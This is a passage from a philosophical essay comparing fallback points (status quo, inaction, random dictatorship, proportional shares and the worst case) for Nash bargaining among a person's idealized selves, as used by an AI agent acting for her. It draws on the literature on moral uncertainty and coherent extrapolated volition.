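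Using the status quo as the fallback also risks counting her attachments twice. If self A and self B are good idealizations, they already care about her promises and colleagues, and their utilities already reflect the harm of letting people down. Giving the present extra weight through the fallback makes sense mainly if the models have left something out. They quite likely have, which is a reason to be cautious about the models but doesn't give self A a special claim.

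### Mistakes and accidents in the present

Ana's present life can still reflect mistakes that her idealized selves no longer make. Suppose she spends so much time on research because she wrongly believes that her department will otherwise dismiss her. Neither idealized self holds this belief, but if the status quo is the fallback, the research days it led to still strengthen self A's bargaining position. If Ana had not made the mistake, her present life might be worth (45, 25) instead of (60, 10). Without the joint project, the bargain would then be (60, 40) instead of (75, 25), so the false belief gains self A 15 units. With the joint project, the bargain is c in both cases, so the mistake does no harm.

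Luck can shift the bargain in the same way, even when no one has made a mistake. Perhaps Ana does so much research because she won a grant two years ago, when a childcare crisis could just as easily have kept her at home. If her status quo were (10, 60), the bargain would be (45, 77.5), or a 56% chance of the joint project and a 44% chance of a year with her family. Self A would get 45 instead of 80 because of a funding committee's decision, even though her selves' preferences and options would be the same.

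A defender could say that every life starts somewhere and that Ana should take hers as it is. This is reasonable advice about which options to consider, because past luck limits what she can do next. It's a less convincing reason to give self A better terms when the same options remain open.

Repeated bargains make the problem worse. Suppose the agent uses the inaction fallback in the first year and the lottery picks b, so Ana spends the year with her family. If the agent then treats her new situation as the status quo, the fallback is (0, 100). Any change would leave self B with less, so a draw that had a 25% chance determines the outcome in every later year. The agent could avoid this by fixing the status quo at a particular date, but it would have to justify the date.

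### Unfair starting points

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In 1955, R. B. Braithwaite imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live in adjoining rooms and have the same free hour each evening. Each most wants to play while the other is silent. Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing at once, but Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, prefers both playing to silence. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Matthew gets more because he minds the noise less, so he can more easily threaten to play regardless.

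John Rawls objected in 1971 that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He thought that Braithwaite's method lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, sets out Rawls's later view that fair cooperation must benefit people relative to a suitable benchmark, which is equality. Rawls contrasted this with mere mutual advantage, which compares each person's result with their "present or expected future situation". Ana's status quo is her present situation, and inaction gives her expected future one. By Rawls's standard, a bargain would not be fair just because everyone gained relative to either fallback.

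David Gauthier accepted that morality could rest on a bargain between self-interested people, but he rejected some starting points for it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by leaving others worse off than no interaction would have, unless they had to do so to avoid a loss of their own. One of his reasons was that people won't keep an agreement that rests on past coercion. If masters free their slaves in return for continued service, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving once the coercion has ended.

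Gauthier's correction doesn't work for idealized selves. Self A would have Ana's whole year and get 100 if self B didn't exist, and self B would likewise get 100 without self A. The corrected starting point would therefore be (100, 100), but no option gives both selves 100, so there would be nothing to bargain over. Separate people would still have their own time and labour if they never interacted, but self A and self B have only Ana's, so each makes the other worse off just by having a say. Gauthier's worry about keeping agreements doesn't apply either, since neither self can walk out of the bargain once the agent has acted on it.

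Rawls's benchmark is easier to apply. Equality between two equally weighted selves might mean that each has an equal chance of directing Ana's year, which suggests a lottery between their favourite options as the fallback. But this benchmark is relevant only if one of a person's selves can treat another unfairly, which is doubtful because the selves have no lives of their own to lose. The same person, Ana, has the research days and misses the family days, so it's hard to identify anyone who has been wronged.

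This doubt weakens the case for the status quo fallback at least as much as it supports it. If a bad starting point can't wrong self B, then self A can't be wronged by losing a good one. The claim to Ana's present life is her own rather than self A's, and she might gladly give it up.

A weaker form of the objection to unfair starting points still applies. If the bargain is supposed to show what is good for Ana, its result should depend only on things that bear on her good. Unless a funding committee's decision two years ago changed her options or what she cares about, it doesn't bear on her good, and a bargain whose result depended on it would be misleading.

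In some cases there is also a real victim. Suppose Ana's employer persuaded her to give up her weekends by lying about a coming round of redundancies. If the status quo is the fallback, the lie gives self A a strong bargaining position, and the employer gets more of Ana's time as a result. The procedure acts in Ana's name, yet it passes part of the benefit to the employer who wronged her. This seems a good reason to correct the status quo for fraud and coercion, even if selves have no rights against each other.

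### An agent without a mandate

The case for inaction is that a deadlock leaves Ana's agent with no authority to act. Doing nothing also seems to keep the agent from being responsible for harm. Vika argues that if someone dies while an agent remains undeployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact on the world. Inaction also appeals to self B because it gives no credit to habits that would fade without constant support.

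But Ana had asked her agent to renew her commitments before her selves started to disagree. The agent still has a mandate to maintain her life, even without one to change it. An assistant who stopped paying the rent because of a dispute about next year's holidays would be neglecting his duties. The argument from authority therefore supports the status quo.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a system driving a car on a motorway. Going back to the moment the system started doesn't remove the danger, since it may have taken over from a human driver at full speed. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where doing nothing always ends in a crash, a penalty based on inaction wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.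 Similarly, if the fallback in a bargain is a crash, almost any arrangement counts as an improvement for everyone, so requiring that nobody lose rules out very little.

Comparing outcomes with and without the agent helps in the driving case, because without the agent the human would still have been driving, but it doesn't help when the danger would have arisen without any agent.

### When inaction is a catastrophe for one self

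A patient will die unless her agent books one of two treatments. One of her idealized selves has 99% of the weight and prefers the first treatment, and the other has 1% and prefers the second. Each self gives its preferred treatment a utility of 1 and the other 0, so the treatments have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1). The majority self thinks death is a catastrophe and gives it −100. The minority self, perhaps after years of religious reflection, thinks death is no worse than the first treatment and gives it 0. Inaction therefore has utilities (−100, 0).

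Let x be the chance of the first treatment. The agent chooses x to maximize

(100 + x)^0.99 × (1 − x)^0.01

At x = 0, the minority self gets its way for certain, and the majority self already has a gain of 100 because the patient lives. Giving the majority self a 1% chance of its favourite treatment raises its gain by 0.01%, which after weighting by 0.99 adds about 0.0099% to the product. The same change cuts the minority self's gain by 1%, which after weighting by 0.01 lowers the product by about 0.01%, slightly more than the increase. As x rises, each further point adds proportionally less to the majority's gain and takes proportionally more from the minority's, so x = 0 maximizes the product. The Nash solution is therefore the second treatment for certain, which gives the self with 1% of the weight its full gain.

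Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition for this result, for a choice between two options and lotteries over them. Write w1 and w2 for the weights, u1 and u2 for the utilities, and d1 and d2 for the fallback utilities. If self 1 prefers option a1 and self 2 prefers option a2, self 2 gets a2 for certain when

w2/w1 > [(u1(a1) − u1(a2)) / (u1(a2) − d1)] × [(u2(a2) − d2) / (u2(a2) − u2(a1))]

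This generalizes the comparison at x = 0 to any numbers. The first fraction compares what self 1 would gain from getting its own option with how far a2 already puts it above the fallback. The second compares self 2's gain over the fallback with what it would lose by giving up a2. For the patient, the weights give 1/99 on the left. On the right, the first fraction is 1/100 and the second is 1, so the condition narrowly holds.

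The worse the majority self rates death, the less say it has over which treatment keeps her alive. If it put death at −10 instead, it would have an 89% chance of its favourite treatment, and at −50 a 49% chance. The chance falls by one percentage point for each further unit, reaching zero at −99.

This result depends on the catastrophe being one-sided. If the minority self also thought death slightly worse than the first treatment and put it at −1, the fallback would be (−100, −1) and the second fraction would double. The condition would then fail, and the majority self's chance of its favourite would rise from zero to 98%. The only change would be one unit in how the minority self values death, an outcome that neither self wants and the agent will not allow.

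Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the result is unsurprising, because the majority is in "a very weak bargaining position", but that this doesn't make it any more acceptable to someone troubled by fanaticism. They are unsure whether the condition holds in the real cases that worry people. Among idealized selves, the exact condition is probably rare, because few selves would be indifferent to a disaster. Milder versions could still be common wherever one self depends on the agent's help much more than another does.

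The patient's agent could use a safer fallback than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest a default policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the side effects of an agent's actions. It pairs each intended action with a "minimal-authority safe default", the action that keeps the same intent but commits the agent to least in the outside world. The contract fixes this default in advance, so the operator can't pick a convenient one after seeing the price. For the patient, a safe default might be to keep her stable in hospital while the selves go on disagreeing. If that were worth −1 to the majority self and 0 to the minority self, the majority self would have a 98% chance of its favourite treatment.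 But someone would have to decide in advance what counts as safe, and the two selves may disagree about that too.

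## Random dictatorship and proportional shares as the fallback

If the fallback is Ana's present life, or what would follow if her agent did nothing, someone has to describe that situation and defend using it as the fallback. Random dictatorship avoids this. If the selves can't agree, a lottery picks one of them, with each self's chance equal to its weight, and the agent carries out the winner's favourite option. The disagreement point is what each self can expect from this lottery before the draw.

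Ana's research self and family self have equal weights, so the lottery is equally likely to give her a year of research (a), worth (100, 0), or a year with her family (b), worth (0, 100). The random dictatorship point is therefore (50, 50).

If the agent can't arrange the joint project (c), it tosses a coin between a and b. Any other lottery between them gives one self less than 50, so there is nothing left to bargain over. With the joint project, worth (80, 60), both selves can do better. The product of their gains is largest at (75, 62.5), where moving one more point away from self A towards b would reduce A's gain by 4% and increase self B's by 4%. A lottery that gives Ana a 94% chance of the joint project and a 6% chance of a year with her family reaches this point. The result lies between the status quo bargain of (80, 60) and the inaction bargain of (60, 70).

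### What the lottery ignores

The random dictatorship point depends only on the selves' weights, their favourites, and how they rate each other's favourites. Neither Ana's grant nor her employer's lie about redundancies would change it. It also stays the same if a modeller splits self A into two selves with identical preferences, each with half of A's weight, because both have the same favourite and a year of research still has a 50% chance.

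Random dictatorship also avoids the odd result for the patient whose majority self dreaded death. Death is neither self's favourite, so the lottery gives a 99% chance of the first treatment and a 1% chance of the second, however badly either self rates dying. More generally, an option that every self ranks below some alternative can't be anyone's favourite, so it can't change the fallback. Random dictatorship therefore satisfies the principle that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use to argue for measuring the worst case over the Pareto frontier.

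But because random dictatorship ignores the present, it can leave a self worse off than it is now. Ana's current life is worth 60 to self A. Without the joint project, random dictatorship lowers this to an expected 50, with a 50% chance that Ana loses her research for a whole year. She might reasonably object that her agent gambled with something she already had. The joint project removes this particular objection, because (75, 62.5) is better for both selves than her present life.

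### Tied favourites

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random dictatorship point is not well defined if a party has two or more options tied as favourites and the other parties are not indifferent between them. They set this problem aside, but it could easily arise for Ana.

Suppose Ana could spend her research year at either of two laboratories. Self A values both at 100. Self B values the distant one at 0 and the nearby one at 30, because she could come home at weekends. The fallback is (50, 50) if self A would pick the distant laboratory and (50, 65) if it would pick the nearby one. It seems natural to break the tie in self B's favour, since self A loses nothing. The bargain is then (60, 70).

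Now suppose self A comes to prefer the distant laboratory by a hundredth of a unit. The tie disappears, the fallback drops to (50, 50), and the bargain moves to (75, 62.5). Self A gains 15 units from a preference it would hardly notice. So large a gain is hard to defend, especially when the utilities come from a model that isn't accurate to a hundredth of a unit. With three or more selves, breaking ties in the others' favour may not give an answer, because the others may disagree about which tied option is better.

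### Raiffa's repeated lottery

Random dictatorship sets the fallback by lottery, and Nash's solution then divides the remaining gains by a different rule. Howard Raiffa, who studied arbitration schemes in the early 1950s, proposed a procedure that uses lotteries throughout. Each provisional result becomes the next fallback, and the selves then consider a new lottery whose winner may choose any outcome that leaves the other self no worse off than that fallback.

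| Round | Current fallback | Self A would choose | Self B would choose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | (50, 50) |
| 2 | (50, 50) | (83.3, 50) | (50, 75) | (66.7, 62.5) |
| 3 | (66.7, 62.5) | (75, 62.5) | (66.7, 66.7) | (70.8, 64.6) |

In the second round, self A would choose a mixture of research and the joint project that leaves self B with exactly 50. Self B would choose a mixture of the joint project and a year with the family that leaves self A with exactly 50. Averaging the two mixtures gives (66.7, 62.5), which both selves prefer to a coin toss. The third round reaches the Pareto frontier, so the procedure stops with about an 89% chance of the joint project and an 11% chance of a year with the family.

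Under Raiffa's procedure, self A gets about four units less than in the Nash bargain, and self B gets about two more. The results differ because each round gives each self half of the most it could still gain, so outcomes that neither side would settle for can affect the result. Nash's independence axiom rules this out. Someone who doubts the axiom may prefer Raiffa's procedure, but for Ana the difference is small compared with the 20 units that self A loses when the fallback switches from the status quo to inaction.

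### Negotiating as if by lot

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use the threat of a lottery to encourage bargaining, but they never hold the lottery. In their version of Bostrom's parliament, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates can make deals before they vote. Under proportional-chances voting, each delegate has one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Since even a few votes give an option some chance, a majority has a reason to offer the minority concessions.

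Newberry and Ord then have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, though the option with the most votes actually wins. Real members of parliament would soon notice this, but in a thought experiment one can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

In their example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. The largest block of delegates supports the pie, but the other 60% strongly oppose it. Only the 10% who care about clams strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord judge, without calculating it, that the delegates would most plausibly agree on the curry. The linguine might well win, though, because views with half of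 Kira's credence permit it.

Newberry and Ord distinguish their method from random dictatorship because delegates bargain first and may end up voting for a compromise. For Ana's selves, random dictatorship would be the fallback and the compromise would be the bargain. The distinction matters most when bargaining fails. Suppose self A has 51% of the weight and there is no joint project. The selves negotiate as if a lottery gave self B a 49% chance of getting its way, but they find no deal. The plurality vote then gives Ana a year of research for certain. If self A's weight fell to 49%, she would spend the whole year with her family. With a real lottery, that change would move each self's expected utility by only two units. Pretending there will be a lottery therefore protects minorities only when there is a good compromise to agree on.

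Plurality voting can also produce cyclic preferences. Newberry and Ord show that three equally weighted theories can rank three options so that the parliament, voting on them in pairs, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### A minority with a terrible favourite

Random dictatorship ignores options that every self ranks below some other option, but it is very sensitive to options that only one self likes. Suppose the agent could also send Ana to a remote research station for the year. Self A values the station at 101, one unit more than research at home, and self B values it at −200. The station becomes self A's favourite, which moves the fallback to (50.5, −50) and the bargain from (75, 62.5) to about (83.6, 49.3). Self B loses about 13 units because of an option that would never be part of the deal.

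Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a much more extreme case. An AI acts for all of humanity by holding a parliament like Newberry and Ord's, with a delegate for each person's extrapolated wishes. A tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want them to suffer as much as possible. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless the others offer them something. Since all the delegates expect a lottery, the heretics' delegates treat even a few votes for that punishment as a real danger. To remove it, they agree to vote for a lesser punishment, which then wins easily.

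The fanatics really want punishment, so they aren't bluffing. According to Cederborg, the lesser punishment can be as bad as you like if the AI can come up with something far worse. A reviewer of the post suggests that the same thing could happen with only five people, one of them a sadist, deciding about cake and spanking.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's entry on coherent extrapolated volition. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% then value the lottery at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing, so they would let the 1% use the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky calls this more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from random dictatorship. He adds that the problem can arise without malice, if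 what one party wants happens to be terrible for the others.

Suppose a woman has two idealized selves. One, with 1% of the weight, has brooded for years over an old wrong and wants her to spend the rest of her life in painful penance. The other, with 99%, values an ordinary life at 100 and the penance at −10,000. It would get 100 if it were her only self, but under random dictatorship its fallback is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000, or −1.

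Suppose she could also live in quiet seclusion, which is worth 0 to the majority self. The penitent self values ordinary life at 0, seclusion at 90 and penance at 100. The majority self would accept certain seclusion, since 0 is better than −1. But the Nash solution gives each party a share of the gains from agreement, not just the least it would accept. With the weights as exponents, the bargain gives her a 98% chance of an ordinary life and a 2% chance of seclusion, so the majority self gets about 97.9. The arithmetic in Yudkowsky's note shows what the majority could be made to concede, but how much it would actually concede depends on how the bargain divides the gains.

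This protection has limits. If the penance were worth −1,000,000 to the majority self, that self's fallback would be −9,901. The Nash solution would then be seclusion for certain, and the majority self would lose all 100 of its units to a self with 1% of the weight. Cederborg worries about an AI that can always imagine something worse, so he can reasonably say that the weights only delay the problem.

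### Could one person's selves want this?

Selves of the same person have less opportunity for malice than fanatics do. The majority self has no life of its own, so the penitent self can't punish it directly and can only want something terrible for the woman they both came from. This is probably rare among selves meant to represent what she would want after careful reflection.

An idealized self could still want the person to suffer or die. A person may sincerely believe that she deserves to suffer, and more reflection might strengthen that belief. Or, like Sobel's advisor, an idealized self might think the person is better off dead. If that advisor had 1% of the weight, her death would be part of the fallback even if another self strongly wanted her to live.

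The more likely cases involve no hostility. A self that has come to love solitude might favour a hermitage with no way back, which another self would find unbearable. A self devoted to a cause might give up her savings and her health for it. A year of severe pain is also probably worse than an excellent year is good, so lives can go wrong by more than they can go right. Two sensible selves could therefore each favour a life that would be bad for the other by much more than any life they might agree on would be good.

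Giving strange selves very small weights doesn't solve this. If the penitent self had 0.1% of the weight, a penance worth −100,000 would lower the majority self's fallback by about as much as before. The modeller could instead exclude such selves, on the ground that the extrapolation must have gone wrong. That is reasonable if there is independent evidence of an error, such as a false belief or a mental illness. But if the only evidence is that the self wants something we find appalling, the modeller is deciding what the woman should want before the bargaining starts.

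### Whose preferences count?

Cederborg would fix this by changing which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about a person, Steve, only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else. It would stop the fanatics' delegates from threatening the heretics, because the wish to punish heretics would no longer count.

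He argues that the problem affects any AI that does what a group would like, including one that follows a majority vote, because individuals have little influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He returned to the subject in 2025 in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. His diagnosis seems right for separate people, who have a special claim over what others may want done to them. It also explains why he doesn't simply drop the imaginary lottery, since without it any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

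The remedy is much harder to apply to one person's selves. If the rule protects the selves, it has little to apply to, because neither self has a separate life for the other to have preferences about. If it protects the actual person, every preference in the bargain is about her, and each has to pass one of the two tests.

The penitent self might sincerely think that penance is best for the woman, in which case its preference could count as concern for her well-being. Someone would have to decide whether sincere concern is enough or whether the penance must really be good for her, and the bargain was supposed to help answer that question. The approval test is clearer, since today's woman would almost certainly refuse the penance. But it also gives her a veto over her idealized selves. That would be a bad idea in ordinary cases, where she might refuse good advice, though it looks acceptable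 as a safeguard against extreme ones.

The remedy also misses some of the cases in Yudkowsky's note. A wish to turn all available matter into a monument isn't a preference about Steve, even though fulfilling it would kill him. Similarly, the self devoted to a cause may only want the cause to succeed and have no view about how the woman should live.

A simpler repair would be to exclude from the lottery any self's favourite option that is too bad for another self. The agent would then need a floor for what counts as too bad, such as the woman's present life or a safe default, and would have to justify it in much the same way as a status quo or inaction fallback.

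### Shares instead of chances

People torn between two good uses of their money often split it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) base a fallback on this habit in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Their moral marketplace theory gives each moral theory a representative that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends its own share as it likes. They make a deal only if each of them benefits, and the Nash solution determines which deal.

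In their opening case, Jane is giving away her fortune. According to one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and according to the other, she should fund local soup kitchens. The representatives have nothing to offer each other, so Jane splits the money in proportion to her credences. She would rarely do this if she were maximizing expected value. If she has 60% credence that a dollar does five times as much good through deworming, and 40% credence in the reverse, expected value is highest when she gives everything to deworming.

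A case they call Procreation shows when the representatives would depart from the split. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She could fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme, or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the two theories value her donations at

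10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends its half on its favourite programme, the programmes cancel out and both theories get 0. Spending all the money on malaria nets is worth 3 to each, so both would gain by agreeing to do that. No other deal has a larger product of gains, because the two values always add up to 6m, where m is the share of the money spent on nets. Their total therefore can't exceed 6, and the product is largest when each is 3. Without a binding deal, each representative would still prefer to fund its own programme whatever the other did, so together they would waste the money.

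Similarly, one of Ana's selves might spend its evenings arranging work trips and the other might spend them cancelling those trips, even though both would prefer that she used the time to sleep.

### Do the selves own anything?

Kaczmarek and colleagues think the comparison with a market gives their fallback a principled basis, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a fallback that gives satisfactory verdicts. The comparison explains why a party may refuse a deal, since people in a market can always keep what they own. But one person's selves own only what someone assigns to them. Giving self A half the weight in decisions about Ana's life doesn't obviously give it half her days, let alone half her research salary.

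Setting the fallback by shares also doesn't settle how much the weights should count in the bargaining that follows. Leaving them out of the exponents in the Nash solution can make a large difference for idealized selves, though Kaczmarek and colleagues, who leave them out, say it makes no important difference for their purposes. Suppose Ana's self A becomes two identical selves with a quarter of her days each, and the fallback stays at (50, 50). Without weights in the exponents, self A's gain counts twice in the product, and the bargain moves from (75, 62.5) to (80, 60). The penitent self benefits even more, getting a 51% chance of seclusion instead of 2% from the fallback of (−1, 1). Anyone who uses shares for a person's selves should therefore keep the weights as exponents too.

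Kaczmarek and colleagues' treatment of ties is more helpful. George is fairly confident of a commonsense morality that lets him either buy his dream car or give the money to fight malaria, but he has some credence in a utilitarianism that requires him to give. The commonsense representative doesn't mind how it spends its share. They conclude that George may give everything, or give only the utilitarian share and put the rest towards the car. For Ana, this would mean treating more than one bargain as acceptable when a self has tied favourites. This avoids an arbitrary tie-breaker, but Ana still has to choose one of the bargains.

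### Where shares and lotteries diverge

When a self's utility is proportional to the resources it gets, shares and lotteries give the same fallback. In Procreation, a coin toss for Jane's entire fortune also gives each theory an expected value of 0. If half a year of research is worth 50 to Ana's self A and half a year with her family is worth 50 to self B, dividing the days equally gives (50, 50), as random dictatorship does.

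Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this equivalence as a weakness of bargaining. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to give to poverty relief or animal welfare and is drawn to splitting his budget. If each theory's utility is proportional to the money its cause gets, the Nash solution ranks a split and a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people like James would be just as happy with the coin toss. Ana probably wouldn't be just as happy with one either. If she would rather have six months of each option than a gamble on a whole year of one, her selves' utilities should reflect that preference, and shares and lotteries will then no longer give the same fallback.

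Suppose the first months of research and the first months with her family are the most valuable, so that half a year of each is worth (70, 70). Both selves do better than with the coin toss, and no available outcome is better for both, so they would keep to their shares. Now suppose instead that research needs long unbroken stretches and half a year of it is worth only 20 to self A, while half a year with the family is still worth 50 to self B. The share fallback is (20, 50), and the bargain is (60, 70). With a lottery as the fallback, self A would get 75. Shares put a self at a disadvantage if its favourite way of life is worth little when it gets only part of the time.

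In Mining Safari, another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, literally dividing resources would be disastrous. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in another. There is only time to block one shaft fully, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Partly blocking both kills them all. A person is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, which Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose gives it a quarter of the weight.

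| Choice | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each representative used its half of the bricks on its preferred shaft, both would get 0. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore replace shares with lottery tickets when a choice can't be divided. Each representative then has a 50% chance of deciding, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both representatives do better by agreeing to block neither shaft, which is worth 16 and 8. (Kaczmarek and colleagues say that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would then survive, which should make the values 18 and 9, but the agreement beats the lottery either way.) The Nash solution is to block neither shaft even if the fallback is (0, 0).

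The marketplace therefore uses random dictatorship for indivisible choices, and it has the same difficulty when no deal is possible. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The authors offer an alternative in which the person takes the option the lottery is most likely to select. Like Newberry and Ord's plurality vote, this avoids gambling but gives the minority nothing when there is no compromise.

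Ana faces both kinds of choice. She can divide her weekends and savings, but not the choice of which city to live in or whether to have another child. An agent that used shares for divisible choices and lotteries for indivisible ones would often have to decide which kind it was facing. Moving abroad for a job is indivisible if the contract is for a year, but not if she can commute.

Proportional shares also don't reliably protect one self when another self's favourite option is terrible for it. With 1% of the woman's time, the penitent self could make her suffer for three or four days a year. If each day of penance does the same harm, the majority self's fallback is again −1. It would be higher if only a lifetime of penance did serious damage. But some harms take little time to inflict. The penitent self could send a false confession to her employer and her family in a single afternoon. The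 majority self would then face that harm for certain, whereas a lottery would have given it a 99% chance of escaping.

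## The worst case as the fallback

The worst-case fallback gives each self the lowest utility it would get from any option in a stated set, as if every self's worst result had happened at once. It ignores the selves' weights, whereas under random dictatorship a self with 1% of the weight has only a 1% chance of imposing an option that another self dreads.

Self A's worst result is a year with Ana's family (b), and self B's is a year of research (a). Each self values its worst result at 0, so Ana's worst-case point is (0, 0). Her agent can't bring this about, because any mixture of her options gives the two selves at least 70 units in total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it the anti-utopia point and note that it need not match any available option. It can therefore serve only as a baseline for measuring gains, not as a prediction of what follows a deadlock.

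The stated set can be all the available options or only those on the Pareto frontier. For Ana the two versions are the same, because a and b are both on the frontier.

Engineers use the frontier version when a design has to do well by several measures at once. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) calls it the nadir point and describes it as a standard choice of disagreement point. The paper also gives a shortcut, the pseudo-nadir, which avoids searching the whole frontier by taking the worst values only among the designs that are best by one measure. The two points are the same for two selves with no tied favourites, but may differ for three. Suppose three selves have favourites worth (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10), and a compromise between the first two selves is worth (9, 9, 0). The worst case over the frontier is (5, 5, 0), but the shortcut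 gives (5, 5, 5), which excludes the compromise from the bargaining.

### A floor under everyone

In welfare economics, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, ranked states of society using a similar baseline. They assumed an "origin", a state that is among the worst for every individual. Given this origin, they set out criteria that a reasonable ranking should satisfy and proved that a ranking based on Nash's product satisfies them.

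A reference point is hard to do without. Vartiainen cites results showing that no rule for collective choice can satisfy the standard bargaining axioms using only the parties' utilities. A reference point avoids this problem by letting the rule compare gains. Setting it at each party's worst outcome has the further advantage that no party starts with something the others must compensate it for giving up.

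Nakamura and Kaneko's origin is a single state that is terrible for everyone, and idealized selves may not share one. Even death, which seems the obvious candidate, may not qualify, because one of the patient's selves thought it no worse than the treatment she liked less. Combining each self's separate minimum doesn't require a shared terrible state, but the resulting baseline may be impossible.

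Like random dictatorship, the worst case gives Ana's present life no special standing. It also has the advantage of excluding no outcome on the frontier in advance, since each one is at least as good for every self as the fallback.

With (0, 0) as the fallback, Ana's bargain is the joint project (c), worth (80, 60). Moving towards b until self A loses one unit would reduce self A's gain by 1.25% and raise self B's by only 0.8%. Moving towards a until self A gains one unit would raise self A's gain by 1.25% and reduce self B's by 5%. The bargain remains c for any weight on self A between 40% and 80%, so it doesn't depend on exactly equal weights.

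Without the joint project, the bargain is a coin toss between a and b. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that when there are only two options and lotteries over them, the Nash solution with the worst case as the disagreement point gives each party its favourite with a probability equal to its weight, as random dictatorship does.

Ng (1981) objected in *Bentham or Nash?* that multiplying gains from a very low floor could let a barely perceptible change for someone very badly off outweigh enormous changes for everyone else. For example, if self B had 1 unit and self A had 100, raising B to 2 would justify cutting A to just over 50. A rule that almost never shuts anyone out is easier to like among selves of one person than among the separate people Ng was writing about, but it's still a strange reason for Ana to give up half her research.

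### The grant nobody would make

The two versions give different results when everyone considers some options bad. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications, and the last is for a project to inject rats with one randomly chosen chemical after another.

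| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| a1: cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| a2: leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| a3: eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| a4: migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose first that nobody has submitted a4 and that the theories have equal weight. The all-animals theory does worst with the cash transfers, at 10, and the humans-only theory does worst with the leaflets, at 0, so the fallback is (10, 0). The cash transfers and the leaflets each leave one theory with no gain, so the product of the gains is zero for both. Eradicating the disease (a3) gives gains of 5 and 9, for a product of 45. No lottery does better, so a3 wins.

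When the rat proposal is added, the fallback drops to (−50, 0) if the worst case covers all the options. The cash transfers then have gains of 60 and 10, for a product of 600, while eradicating the disease has gains of 65 and 9, for a product of 585. Again, no lottery has a higher product, so Abdullah funds the cash transfers (a1).

The theory on which rats matter does worse as a result. Its result falls from 15 to 10 because somebody proposed an experiment that it rates as appalling and that Abdullah was never going to fund. If it had rated the experiment at −30 or higher, the disease project would still have won. The applicant for the cash transfers would have had a reason to submit the rat proposal too.

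The frontier version removes this effect. The cash transfers are better than the experiment on both theories, so a4 isn't on the frontier, the fallback stays at (10, 0), and Abdullah eradicates the disease whether or not the rat proposal arrives. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer this version for that reason. But the same change can be made to methods that add up normalized utilities, so it gives bargaining no advantage over them. The abstract of the final version of their paper, published in 2024, leaves open which of the two approaches is better.

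Including an inferior option doesn't always change the bargain. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' flooding mine, including the option that kills every animal lowers the worst case from (10, 5) to (0, 0), but the bargain is to block neither shaft whichever point is the fallback. The rat proposal changes the bargain because it is far worse for one party than for the other.

The patient's case is lopsided in the same way. If letting her die counts as one of the agent's options, the worst case over all options is the same as the inaction fallback, and the self with 1% of the weight again chooses her treatment. Taking the worst case over only the frontier excludes death, and she then has a 99% chance of the first treatment.

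### Dependence on the menu

An option on the frontier can change the bargain without being part of it. The remote research station is self A's favourite, so it belongs on the frontier and lowers the worst case to (0, −200). The bargain then moves from (80, 60) to about (83, 50), which is a five-in-six chance of the joint project and a one-in-six chance of a year of research. Self B loses ten units because the station is available, even though neither bargain sends Ana there.

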